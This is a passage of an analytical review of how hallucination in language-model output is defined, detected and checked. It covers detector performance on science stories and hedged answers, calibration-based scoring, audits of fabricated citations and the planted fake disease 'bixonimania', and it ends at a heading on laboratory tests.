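Liu and colleagues accept that hedged and unknown claims may need separate rules. They want the evaluator to keep "X is true" apart from "X is likely true", and they leave the second outside their definition unless the writer gives a number, as in "X is 70% likely". (Even then, one outcome can't refute the claim. It would take many such forecasts to show that the 70% was wrong.)

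It would help to treat a flat statement in nonfiction as also claiming that the writer has evidence for it. The story about the train would then contain a second, false claim, that some source reports the journey. A conjecture in a research proposal would contain no such claim, because its readers know that the evidence doesn't exist yet. A detector using this rule would have to recognize which statements a text presents as established, so some of the difficulty would return to choosing the checkable claims.

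### One false claim in a long text

Counting a text as hallucinated if it contains even one false claim works badly for long texts. If a text has $n$ independent claims and each has a probability $p$ of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 200 claims and a 1% error rate, this is about 87%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% still leaves an 18% chance. Under this rule, nearly every nonfiction book would count as hallucinated, even those by careful human authors, and a book with one wrong date would get the same label as a book with a hundred invented results.

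Real errors aren't independent, since a model that gets one fact wrong may build further claims on it. This lowers the chance that a text contains any error. If the 200 claims came in 40 groups of five, each entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance would be about 33%. The average number of false claims would still be two, but any text with errors would contain at least five, and the yes-or-no label would not show that either.

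In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same rule to fit biographies into their theory, but they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination based on the number of errors. Grading by degree seems right for most long texts. The framework of Liu and colleagues allows it, because the truth function labels every claim separately and an evaluator can report the share of false claims instead of a single verdict.

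The stricter rule makes sense where any mistake is dangerous, as in a list of drug doses. Neither measure weights errors by how much they matter. Ten wrong dates in the background section of a research proposal may be harmless, while one false premise can make the proposed experiment pointless.

### References with gaps

A definition that relies on a reference works best when the reference is complete. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies its definition to small grid-based games, chess positions and records of an AI agent working at a Linux command line. A program has access to the state of each game, so it can mark the answers without human annotators. In some levels a notice board contradicts what the model has observed, and the paper's explicit conflict policy gives priority to the model's own observations.

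The best model on the grid games, GPT-5.5, gave false answers to 5.0% of the questions. The rate was 0.4% for questions it could answer directly from its current observation and 25.3% for questions about cause and effect, such as what would happen after an action. These results show that the framework can separate different kinds of error. But the answers were of fixed types, such as yes or no, a number or a location, and the error rates are for single answers. Long essays also don't come with a program that can be used to check everything they might mention.

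Liu and colleagues concede that open-ended questions have no single complete reference. They say the evaluator should choose a limited one and state its version, for instance a copy of Wikipedia from a certain date or a set of clinical guidelines. The evaluator then judges "referential consistency" with that source instead of absolute truth.

Checking statements against a fixed reference such as Wikipedia makes results reproducible, but it also makes factuality much like faithfulness, where a summary is checked against its news article. This is most harmful for scientific writing that overturns an accepted view. If the reference is last year's guidelines, a correct finding that contradicts them is marked false until somebody updates the reference. A conflict policy that ranks new experiments above guidelines would avoid this, but it would also rank weak new experiments above well-supported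 guidelines. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies can be subjective.

Annotators can disagree even when the reference is fixed. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, had five annotators judge whether a reference text entailed each output. They were split on 29% to 32% of the items. The annotators were paid, fluent English speakers rather than specialists, and experts might have agreed more often. But these items already had an agreed reference, whereas an evaluator of open-ended writing would first have to choose one.

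### The dispute over the definition

In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched 14 databases, found 333 publications that defined "hallucination", and concluded that researchers had no consistent definition. Some early uses were positive. In computer vision around 2000, the word could mean adding plausible detail to a blurry image. This is closer to what a novelist wants from a model than to what a summarizer should do.

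The main alternative to defining hallucination by references is defining it by confidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a confident incorrect answer. They categorize answers such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe" separately, because readers can tell from them that the model may be wrong. Only 35% of the 91 papers they examined defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

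Kim and colleagues classify a model's errors by rewording the question in about ten ways. If any version gets the correct answer, the model had access to the knowledge and the original error is a "semantic illusion". If every version gets a confident wrong answer, it is a "confabulation". If none is correct but at least one expresses uncertainty, the error isn't a hallucination.

Under that last rule, a confident wrong answer may not be labeled a hallucination if the model answered "I don't know" to a reworded question, even though the user never asked the reworded one. The test also needs a known correct answer, which an untested hypothesis doesn't have.

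A related view is that hallucination is mainly a failure of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest discouraging guesses by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3 points, this threshold is 75%.

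Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 4,326 short factual questions under this scoring. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. This is strong evidence that the models were overconfident. It is weaker evidence about essays, because the paper deliberately leaves out responses that contain several vague claims.

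Liu and colleagues reply that calibration can't repair a mistaken picture of the world. They imagine an agent that doesn't know a web page has a "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it will say it's unsure how to continue, so it won't hallucinate, but it won't complete the task either. This shows that calibration isn't enough to make a model useful. It's a weak argument about how to define hallucination, though, because Liu and colleagues agree that the cautious agent hasn't hallucinated.

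A better argument against the confidence view is that it also needs a reference, because nobody can call an answer confidently incorrect without knowing what would make it correct. Novelists state almost everything with confidence, and only the choice of reference distinguishes an invented murder from a false accusation. Confidence is still worth recording, because a false statement is less likely to mislead readers if it comes with a warning. But it works better as an extra label on a claim than as a replacement for the reference.

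Liu and colleagues also argue for a shared framework over separate criteria for each task, even though researchers have made good progress on summaries, questions and agents without a common definition. They say a shared framework helps to predict which remedies will carry over from one task to another. Retrieving documents, for example, helps a model answer factual questions because the relevant facts are in those documents. It helps much less with "If gravity doubled, would birds still be able to fly?", where the model has to work out the answer. A shared framework can also explain why a model gets better at faithful summaries but worse at factual accuracy, because the two tests use different references.

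The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Van Deemter insists that the task matters enormously, and Liu and colleagues leave the reference, the view and the conflict policy to be set for each task. Their framework works well as a checklist for anyone designing a test, but it doesn't determine which reference to use. Two reviewers of a historical novel could both follow the definition exactly and still disagree about whether the wrong date for a battle was a hallucination, if one checked it against the historical record and the other against the world of the story.

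## How existing detectors behave on reformulated, hedged and unfamiliar text

Science stories for lay readers are a hard test for factual-consistency detectors. Each story has a clear source, the research paper, but a good story deliberately departs from the paper's wording. In *Hallucination or Creativity*, Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026) built a system that turns research papers into stories for chosen audiences, ran six detectors on the same stories, and reviewed the results by hand.

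### Six detectors on science stories

The crudest detector treated every capitalized word as a possible fact and flagged any that didn't appear in the paper. It flagged "AI" when the paper had only "Artificial Intelligence", as well as plurals, possessives and capitalized metaphors. A more selective detector used spaCy, a program that finds names in text, to check only people and organizations. It caught invented authors and institutions, which were the most common hallucinations in these stories, but it couldn't detect a wrong scientific claim, an invented dataset or an unsupported statement about causes.

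MIRAGE, a published detector, rewrites a passage several times and flags ideas that change or disappear between versions. It consistently flagged explanatory analogies and plain-language substitutes for technical terms. We would expect this because a writer could explain the same idea with many analogies, and few of them would stay the same across several rewrites.

Two of the detectors were model judges that received both the full paper and the story. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, missed some invented affiliations. It also hallucinated, reporting that some names were invented when they were in the paper. GPT 5.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, came closer to human judgment but was too strict. It marked harmless background as hallucination because the paper didn't mention it.

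Argese and colleagues built the last detector, a hybrid, from the parts that had worked. It picks out capitalized words, acronyms and numbers in the story and looks up the most similar sentences in the paper. It flags a word if none of those sentences contains it and the similarity is below a threshold.

In one story about a paper on medical images, the hybrid detector raised a false alarm and missed an error. The story introduced a system named HERMES by comparing it to Hermes, the swift messenger god of ancient Greece. The detector flagged this analogy, although Argese and colleagues consider it correct. The detector did not flag the story's explanation of the abbreviation FM as "flash memory". In the paper, FM stands for "foundation models", large models that people adapt to many tasks.

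The detector responds mainly to wording. The Hermes sentence keeps the paper's meaning but is worded very differently, while the false "flash memory" sentence closely resembles the paper's text. The detector may have had nothing to flag in "flash memory", because the term has no capital letters and the abbreviation FM comes from the paper. Adjusting the threshold didn't help, because a setting that catches more errors also flags more analogies.

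This is good evidence that such mistakes happen, but it doesn't show how often. Argese and colleagues give no counts of false alarms or misses, and they judged detectors on their own system's output.

A larger study of human writing suggests that false alarms would be frequent. In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) hired annotators with biomedical degrees to compare 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews with the scientific abstracts. You and Guo assume that everything in the summaries is true because the same authors wrote both. Of the 2,740 sentences in the summaries, 1,213 (44%) added an explanation, such as a definition or background, and the abstracts didn't directly support 796 of those. A detector that perfectly checked every sentence against the abstract would flag those 796, or 29% of all the sentences, even though they are presumably true.

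You and Guo's remedy is to sort the sentences first, then check the explanations against medical reference works as well as the abstract. This outperformed the existing metrics they tried. But the sorting is difficult even for people, and annotators' agreement on whether a sentence was an explanation had a kappa of only 0.43.

Checking summaries only against their source can reverse a comparison between people and models. Earlier studies that did this found models' summaries more consistent with the source than people's. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instead used four methods that check claims against outside knowledge, including FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, and found that people's summaries scored higher by an average of 0.04 to 0.13.

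### StoryScore

Because none of the detectors worked well, Argese and colleagues gave hallucination only a tenth of the weight in StoryScore, their overall measure of a science story:

$$\text{StoryScore} = 0.3R + 0.2B + 0.2P + 0.1T + 0.1N + 0.1H$$

Each part runs from 0 to 1:

- $R$ is the share of the paper's distinct words, leaving out common ones like "the", that also occur in the story.
- $B$ is BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning by comparing numerical representations of their words.
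- $P$ falls when instructions to the model leak into the story, such as a line that begins "Rules:".
- $T$ compares the section titles with the planned ones.
- $N$ falls when the story keeps repeating a three-word phrase.
- $H$ is 1 minus the share of people and organizations in the story that the paper doesn't mention. It uses the spaCy detector, the most stable of the six.

On a set of 76 stories, Argese and colleagues compared their system before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular task. The average StoryScore rose from 0.560 to 0.787. Multiplying each change by its weight shows where the gain came from:

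| Part | Weight | Before | After | Effect on StoryScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the paper ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.390 | 0.472 | +0.025 |
| Similar meaning ($B$) | 0.2 | 0.780 | 0.815 | +0.007 |
| No leaked instructions ($P$) | 0.2 | 0.011 | 1.000 | +0.198 |
| Planned section titles ($T$) | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.998 | +0.001 |
| No repetition ($N$) | 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.903 | +0.001 |
| No unsupported names ($H$) | 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.925 | −0.003 |

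About 0.198 of the 0.227 gain, or 87%, came from removing leaked instructions. This is an improvement, because a story full of instructions is unreadable, but it has little to do with truth. The average share of unsupported names rose from 4.3% to 7.5%, which lowered the total score by only 0.003. Even if every name in the fine-tuned stories had been unsupported, their average score would still have been about 0.69, compared with 0.560 for the original model.

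The small weight makes sense given how unreliable the detectors were, but it also means that StoryScore can't serve as a check on accuracy. Argese and colleagues report that the name check didn't penalize metaphors, but by its definition a comparison with Sherlock Holmes would count as a hallucination if spaCy recognized the name and the paper never mentioned Holmes. $R$, the part with the largest weight, rewards reusing the paper's vocabulary, and Argese and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalize a story for simplifying a lot.

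They chose the weights by hand after looking at the system's output. They found the scores consistent with their own reading of the stories, but left comparison with independent readers' ratings for future work. So the score may be useful for comparing versions of one system, but there is no evidence yet that readers would rank the stories in the same order.

### Disagreement between detectors

Detectors are also inconsistent on much more ordinary text. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of metric on four datasets of dialogue and question answering, using 37 language models. On most of the data, the metrics correlated weakly or not at all, so two detectors could rank the same answers in largely unrelated orders.

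The detectors' agreement with human labels depended heavily on the dataset. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three datasets of the kind it was built for. On two others it scored 0.49 and 0.53, where random guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56. GPT-4, used as a model judge, was the most reliable, averaging 0.74 and never scoring below 0.66.

The "mirage" comes from datasets in which most answers are hallucinated. On two of these, two metrics seemed to agree with each other and with better detectors only because they labeled every answer a hallucination. Such a detector would also flag every sentence of a good science story.

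Researchers often leave creative writing out of tests of hallucination detectors. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) started with one million real conversations between people and chatbots, then filtered them by language, length and content to about 48,000. They then removed the groups of conversations that mainly involved writing stories or computer code, because such output is hard to judge objectively, leaving about 25,600.

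Even without those groups, detection was difficult. Three annotators who labeled the same 200 conversations agreed with a kappa of 0.591. The best of six open models, judging each answer separately, caught 65% of the hallucinated answers, and 63% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. These models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so disagreement among annotators is probably the more lasting problem.

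### Text unlike the training data

Some detectors examine a language model's internal numbers as it processes text, rather than only the finished text. One of the best known, ReDeEP, estimates how much a model relies on the document it was given and how much on what it learned in training. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP's results on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which people have marked the hallucinations.

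A common measure of such detectors is AUC, the chance that a hallucinated text scores higher than a clean one (0.5 is guessing). The best version of ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.75. Dubanowska and colleagues got 0.71 with a rule that flags all descriptions of data and only those. The rule works because 86% of the descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. ReDeEP's score may therefore reflect the type of task more than the errors. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested a version of ReDeEP on each task separately, the AUC fell to between 0.40 and 0.64.

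Detectors of this kind did little better than guessing on a new dataset. A simple logistic regression classifier had an AUC of 0.80 on RAGTruth, but only 0.51 when Dubanowska and colleagues applied it to questions from another dataset, SQuAD. ReDeEP got 0.52. Neither test involved stories or hypotheses, but stories differ more from typical training examples than one set of factual questions differs from another, so there's little reason to expect these detectors to do better on stories.

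Mixing subjects also makes errors harder to detect. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested three measures of a model's internal state on template answers such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", with the number either right or wrong. The best AUC for large errors was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.75 on the dates of historical events and 0.65 on counting words. With the three subjects mixed, the best was 0.60. The normal range of scores differed so much between subjects that a correct answer in one could look like an error in another.

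Yeats and colleagues largely fixed this by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself. They changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction and measured how far the original's score $f$ was from the average of the altered versions:

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of the altered versions and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The best AUC across the mixed subjects rose to 0.96, even for the smallest errors, so the internal signal can carry over between subjects if the scores are adjusted. But the adjustment requires a specific answer with obvious alternatives, and it's unclear what the altered versions of an analogy or a new hypothesis would be.

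### Why scores can't be compared between benchmarks

A detector's published score depends on the benchmark (the standard set of test examples) as well as on the detector. Someone choosing a detector for a new kind of writing therefore can't compare a score of 0.8 on one benchmark with 0.7 on another, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) explain in *Mycelium*.

Some benchmarks collect errors that models made in ordinary use, while others contain deliberate errors. HaluEval, for example, includes answers that ChatGPT wrote after researchers told it to produce something plausible but false. A detector could do well on such data by learning what deliberate errors look like.

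Many benchmarks only separate hallucinated text from clean text. FaithBench, a set of summaries, also has a label for benign hallucinations, which probably covers harmless analogies. A detector trained on the simpler labels doesn't learn to tell benign hallucinations from other ones.

Benchmarks also differ in the unit of text they score. Suppose a detector highlights "flash memory", while the annotator highlighted "flash memory (FM)-based segmentation". Under exact matching, the detector scores 0. If the benchmark counts characters, the detector found 12 of the annotator's 36 and marked no others, so its F1 is 0.5. If the benchmark labels whole sentences, the detector scores 1. Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in which a single prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00.

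People don't agree on these boundaries either. Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts that several people had annotated and compared each person's highlights with the parts most of the others had marked. The average score was 0.65 when they counted characters but only 0.29 under exact matching. A detector as good as a typical annotator could therefore look very poor under exact matching.

Belikova and Rykov propose a more lenient metric that accepts any highlight lying wholly inside the annotator's. It works well for the "flash memory" case, but they point out that a detector could get a perfect score by highlighting a single character inside every marked passage.

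### Hedged answers

Scientific writers often hedge, so a detector for scientific text shouldn't treat "probably" as a sign of error. The metrics that Kulkarni and colleagues tested gave conflicting scores to refusals to answer, the extreme case of hedging. Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores on a metric based on similarity to known facts but raised their scores on the Critic and GPT-4 metrics.

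Yeats and colleagues tested hedges more directly by inserting words like "probably" or "maybe" into their template answers. With all subjects mixed, the three internal measures detected hedged answers slightly better (AUC of 0.59 to 0.69) than answers with large errors (0.56 to 0.60). The study counts underconfidence as a type of hallucination, so it treats flagging hedges as correct, but a careful scientist would consider such hedging good practice. The templates are very simple, though, and inserting one word into them is very different from hedging a paragraph in a research paper.

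In the broadest study of uncertainty and detection, Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used trivia and other short factual questions, and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods use signs of uncertainty to detect errors. These gave the highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to questions on which the model expressed uncertainty. Confabulations, where the model was confidently wrong under every rewording, averaged 0.54, and semantic illusions, where some rewording produced the right answer, averaged 0.43. The detectors missed 23% of the uncertain cases, 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions.

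The gap widened when the tests used to sort the questions also included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Most of the former confabulations then moved into the uncertain group, and confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of all errors. The detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, in which the model stayed confident even when allowed to express doubt. These are arguably the most dangerous errors, because readers get no warning.

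Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly detect expressed uncertainty, which they don't regard as hallucination. Only 23% of the 91 papers they audited treated detecting hallucination and estimating uncertainty as different tasks, which helps explain this.

The result is weaker evidence about hedged text than it first appears. The label "uncertain" can come from a reworded question, but the detector saw only the original. The model may have answered the original confidently and wrongly, in which case a high hallucination score would be correct. The differences between the average scores are also smaller than the typical spread between the seven detectors.

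The questions also all had known answers, and the model never gave the right one in the "uncertain" cases. In a scientific paper, hedged statements are often true, and a hedged conjecture may not yet be known to be true or false. It's reasonable to infer that detectors built on uncertainty would tend to flag careful scientific prose, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

### Stronger judges and clearer instructions

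Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, often given only brief instructions. A stronger judge that is told what counts as an error in the task might therefore avoid many of these mistakes. GPT 5.1, for example, was much better than Qwen2.5-7B on the science stories.

Clear instructions seem to solve the problem of hedging when a question has a known answer. In *CrossHallu* (2026), the instructions to GPT-4o included the sentence "Expressing uncertainty is not hallucination." Its verdicts matched human labels on 91.1% of 180 sampled answers, with a kappa of 0.82. People can also apply such a rule consistently. The two annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection competition, counted a wrong but hedged answer as an error rather than a hallucination. They agreed with a kappa of at least 0.94 for each of 17 models.

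Guidelines for annotators can also help with the harder question of which additions to accept. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that infers the instructions given to a language model, and a judge that checks whether the system made any up. Agreement between human annotators was at first only 0.532 (kappa). After the researchers rewrote the guidelines to separate unsupported additions from acceptable paraphrases and implied content, agreement rose to 0.746 on a second set of examples.

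Rewriting the judge's prompt raised its agreement with the human labels from 0.441 to 0.705. Some of this gain may not carry over to new text, because the researchers revised the prompt after comparing the judge's results with those same labels. The revision also made the judge stricter about additions, whereas a judge of science stories would need to be more lenient about some of them.

A model judge can identify hallucinations about as well as a person if it has a good reference. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) gave a model judge the medical case, the possible answers and an explanation written by a person. The judge labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But an open-ended story or hypothesis doesn't come with a correct explanation to compare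 it with.

The largest recent test, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, 9,852 items covering five types of error, each with a definition of the relevant type. The model's balanced accuracy was between 77% and 83%, which is useful but leaves many mistakes.

Most of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes on source consistency were false alarms. On 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, it missed only 5.9% of those with hallucinations but flagged 28.8% of the clean ones. About 500 of its 1,390 flags, more than a third, were false alarms, though some of these may be real errors that the annotators missed. This resembles the strictness that Argese and colleagues saw in GPT 5.1, even though RAGTruth contains no science stories.

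Not every model in the same test was strict. Perplexity Decider, which only chooses between preset verdicts, had the same balanced accuracy as GPT-6 Sol on this task but made the opposite mistakes, flagging just 3.2% of the clean responses and missing 31.5% of the hallucinated ones. It cost 9 cents to run on the whole set, compared with almost $11 for GPT-6 Sol. It might suit an editor of lively science stories, but the publisher of a leaflet about drug doses would probably want GPT-6 Sol.

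This is only a partial test of the defenders' reply. Liu, Xue and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, and it might do better if it could reason first. More importantly, their definition of source inconsistency includes anything the source doesn't support, so a judge that followed it perfectly would still flag the true background in a science story. A better test would be to instruct a strong judge to accept analogies and accurate background, then compare its verdicts on many stories with those of expert readers. The instructions would also have to specify what to check the background against, since a paper on medical images can't be used to verify that Hermes was a messenger god.

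## Grounding scientific text in sources, experiments and proofs

A literature review reports what other people have found, so it should be checked against published papers. Papers are much less useful for checking a new hypothesis, which needs an experiment, or a new theorem, which needs a proof.

A sentence that cites a source needs several checks. For "The enzyme blocks the receptor, as Ruiz showed in 2019", an evaluator can check whether Ruiz's paper exists, whether it reports that the enzyme blocks the receptor, and whether that finding is correct. Each check is usually slower and more expensive than the one before, and a sentence can pass one and fail the next.

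### Whether the cited work exists

Older language models often invented references when people asked for them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test on medical reviews in which 28.6% of GPT-4's references and 91.4% of those from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, were hallucinated. It also cites a later test in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers, and only 40% to 50% existed. About 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field, so a model may suggest a real paper because it is famous, even if it isn't the most relevant. Letting a model search for sources reduces invented references but doesn't eliminate them.

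Published papers contain far fewer invented references, but counting them is difficult. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research led to no digital object. In November, he replaced that figure with 0.14%. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that the first figure came mostly from errors in the audit. The audit read references from PDF files, where words often ran together, and its search for DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) captured text beyond the end of the identifier, which made correct DOIs look invented. It also found no citations in 16 of the 50 papers.

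For the second audit, İlter read the references from the surveys' source files and looked them up in several databases. He then reviewed the 326 doubtful cases by hand with the help of an AI assistant. Of the 9,012 references that he could check, 13 were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had called phantoms.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real paper, with the correct identifier, but the author list is invented and the title has "with GPT-4" added. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm this reference.

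The automatic lookup was poor at finding fabrications. It marked 49 references as not found or as having another work's identifier, but only five of these were fabricated. It classified the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. An automatic comparison of authors found only two of the nine chimeric references, and the rest had to be found by reading the entries.

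The 0.14% rate is also less certain than the number of references suggests. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two surveys, and another sample of 50 could easily include no surveys like these, or several. İlter's confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% doesn't account for this clustering because it treats the references as independent. Also, only one person labeled the cases.

Other audits avoid some of these problems by using stricter definitions or estimating only the total. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail to find it and it contains verifiably false details. A reference with missing authors doesn't count if the rest is correct and identifies a real work.

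*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures how far the share of unmatched references has risen since before language models came into use. In an invented example, if 2% of references had no match before and 2.5% have none now, the estimate is 0.5%. This subtraction removes the effect of old problems such as misspelled titles, provided they haven't become more or less common. The paper found a sharp rise in 2023, but an editor can't use its method to identify which references are fake.

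The largest audit that identifies individual fabrications appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, which left out about 28 million others. About one in 24,000 checked references was fabricated, but the share of papers with at least one fabrication rose quickly.

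Two audits of AI conferences found higher shares. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports the figures for three language technology conferences.

| Papers audited | Share with at least one fabricated reference |
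|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) |
| Biomedical papers, first weeks of 2026 | 0.36% (1 in 277) |
| Language technology conferences, 2024 | 0.28% |
| Language technology conferences, 2025 | 2.59% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% (53 of 4,841) |
| İlter's AI surveys, late 2025 and early 2026 | 8% (4 of 50) |

These rows aren't a fair ranking of fields, because the audits used different methods. İlter's surveys also averaged 186 references each, so each had many chances to contain a fake one. The increases within biomedicine and within the language conferences are better evidence that the problem is growing. Language models are a likely cause, although the *Lancet* audit couldn't rule out deliberate manipulation or paper mills (businesses that sell fake research).

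### Whether the cited work supports the statement

An AI can cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't make. Checking for this is much like checking a summary against its article, so the entailment models and model judges built for summaries can help. It is often hard to judge whether the paper supports a claim as strong as the one in the text. For example, a sentence might cite Ruiz's paper as showing that a compound "blocks" a receptor, when the paper reports an 80% drop in the receptor's activity in mouse cells. The sentence exaggerates the effect and omits that the cells came from mice.

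Evaluators often report citation precision and citation recall for a text with citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support whose citations fully support them. If a review has 20 citations and 18 support their sentences, its precision is 0.9. If 30 of its sentences need support and 15 are fully supported by their citations, its recall is 0.5.

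*OpenScholar* (2024) introduced a system that retrieves scientific papers and uses them to answer research questions. Experts compared its answers with 108 written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. These overall preferences don't measure how well the retrieved papers supported the answers.

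The 70% win rate is impressive, especially for a 2024 model, while the 51% is practically a tie. But the main advantages of the system's answers were coverage and organization. An answer that describes ten relevant studies might reasonably beat one that describes six, even if it misreports one of the ten. The win rate doesn't measure how often that happened, so it doesn't replace checking the individual citations.

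### Whether the cited work is right

Bixonimania is a fake disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented to find out whether AI chatbots would repeat false medical information. In 2024 they published a blog post and two scientific-looking preprints about it. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and dark skin around them, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens.

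The team left plenty of clues for human readers. The lead author worked at a university that doesn't exist, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. A peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited one of the preprints, then retracted the paper in 2026. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported the experiment that April.

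The sentence "Blue light causes bixonimania", with a citation to the preprint, would have passed both of the earlier checks, because the preprint existed and contained that claim. It would also have passed a rule that penalizes only contradicted claims, because no real researcher had studied the disease and published a denial. Newly invented facts are especially hard to catch with such a rule, since they appear only in the documents that introduced them.

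Automatic checks that rely on web searches are vulnerable to the same problem. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) graded language models' answers to 8,573 questions based on biomedical papers, using a claim-by-claim method like FActScore's. A model with access to online documents judged the claims. GPT-4o scored 94%, and the twelve open models scored between 74% and 90%. These scores are a reasonable guide to accuracy on established medical knowledge, but a checker of this kind could have found the bixonimania preprints and marked the disease as real.

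Real research can be wrong too. In a test described by a news report in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A citation checker should look for retraction notices, which are easy to find automatically. But most wrong papers are never retracted, and judging whether an unretracted paper is right may take an expert or a new experiment.

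### Hypotheses and later findings

Evidence on a new hypothesis could take years to appear, so evaluators often choose a cut-off date in the past. They give a model only what people knew before that date, ask it for hypotheses, and compare these with findings published afterward.

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025) does this for biomedicine with a benchmark called TruthHypo. It tests four models, two each from the Llama 3 and GPT-4 families, all trained on knowledge from before 2024. Each model works under four conditions:

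- with only what it learned in training
- with a knowledge graph as well, which is a database of known links, for instance between genes and diseases
- with scientific papers as well
- with both the graph and the papers

This gives 16 combinations of model and condition. The benchmark scores them by accuracy and F1, which require a known right answer for every question. Comparing conditions shows whether outside sources help a model guess better, and comparing the two sizes within a family shows whether the larger model guesses better.

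The cut-off is useful only if the evaluator applies it to the model's training data, the papers and the graph, so that nothing later leaks in. A paper from 2024 may also have been a preprint in 2023, so the model may have been trained on the finding before its official publication. Such tests also go out of date. A model released in late 2026 has probably learned many findings from 2024, so a good score could simply mean that it has memorized them.

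The evaluator also has to decide what to do with ideas that nobody has tested. Suppose a model writes 100 hypotheses freely, and later papers confirm 12, contradict 3 and don't mention the other 85. Counting the untested ones as failures gives a score of 12%, while ignoring them gives 12 out of 15, or 80%. If nothing is known about the 85, the share of true hypotheses could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. A benchmark can narrow this range by asking only about links that researchers have since tested, but then the evaluator has already done part of the creative work by finding questions worth asking.

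Even the 80% is probably too high, because researchers publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones. If they publish every confirmation but only a third of the failures, the 3 published failures represent 9 actual failures, and the success rate among tested ideas falls to 12 out of 21, or 57%. Researchers also test fashionable ideas sooner, so more of a model's hypotheses will appear in later papers if it proposes fashionable ones than if it proposes equally true but unusual ones.

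Comparing a model's ideas with later findings is a good test of whether the model can anticipate what scientists will soon report, but a much weaker test of whether its most original ideas are true.

### Laboratory tests

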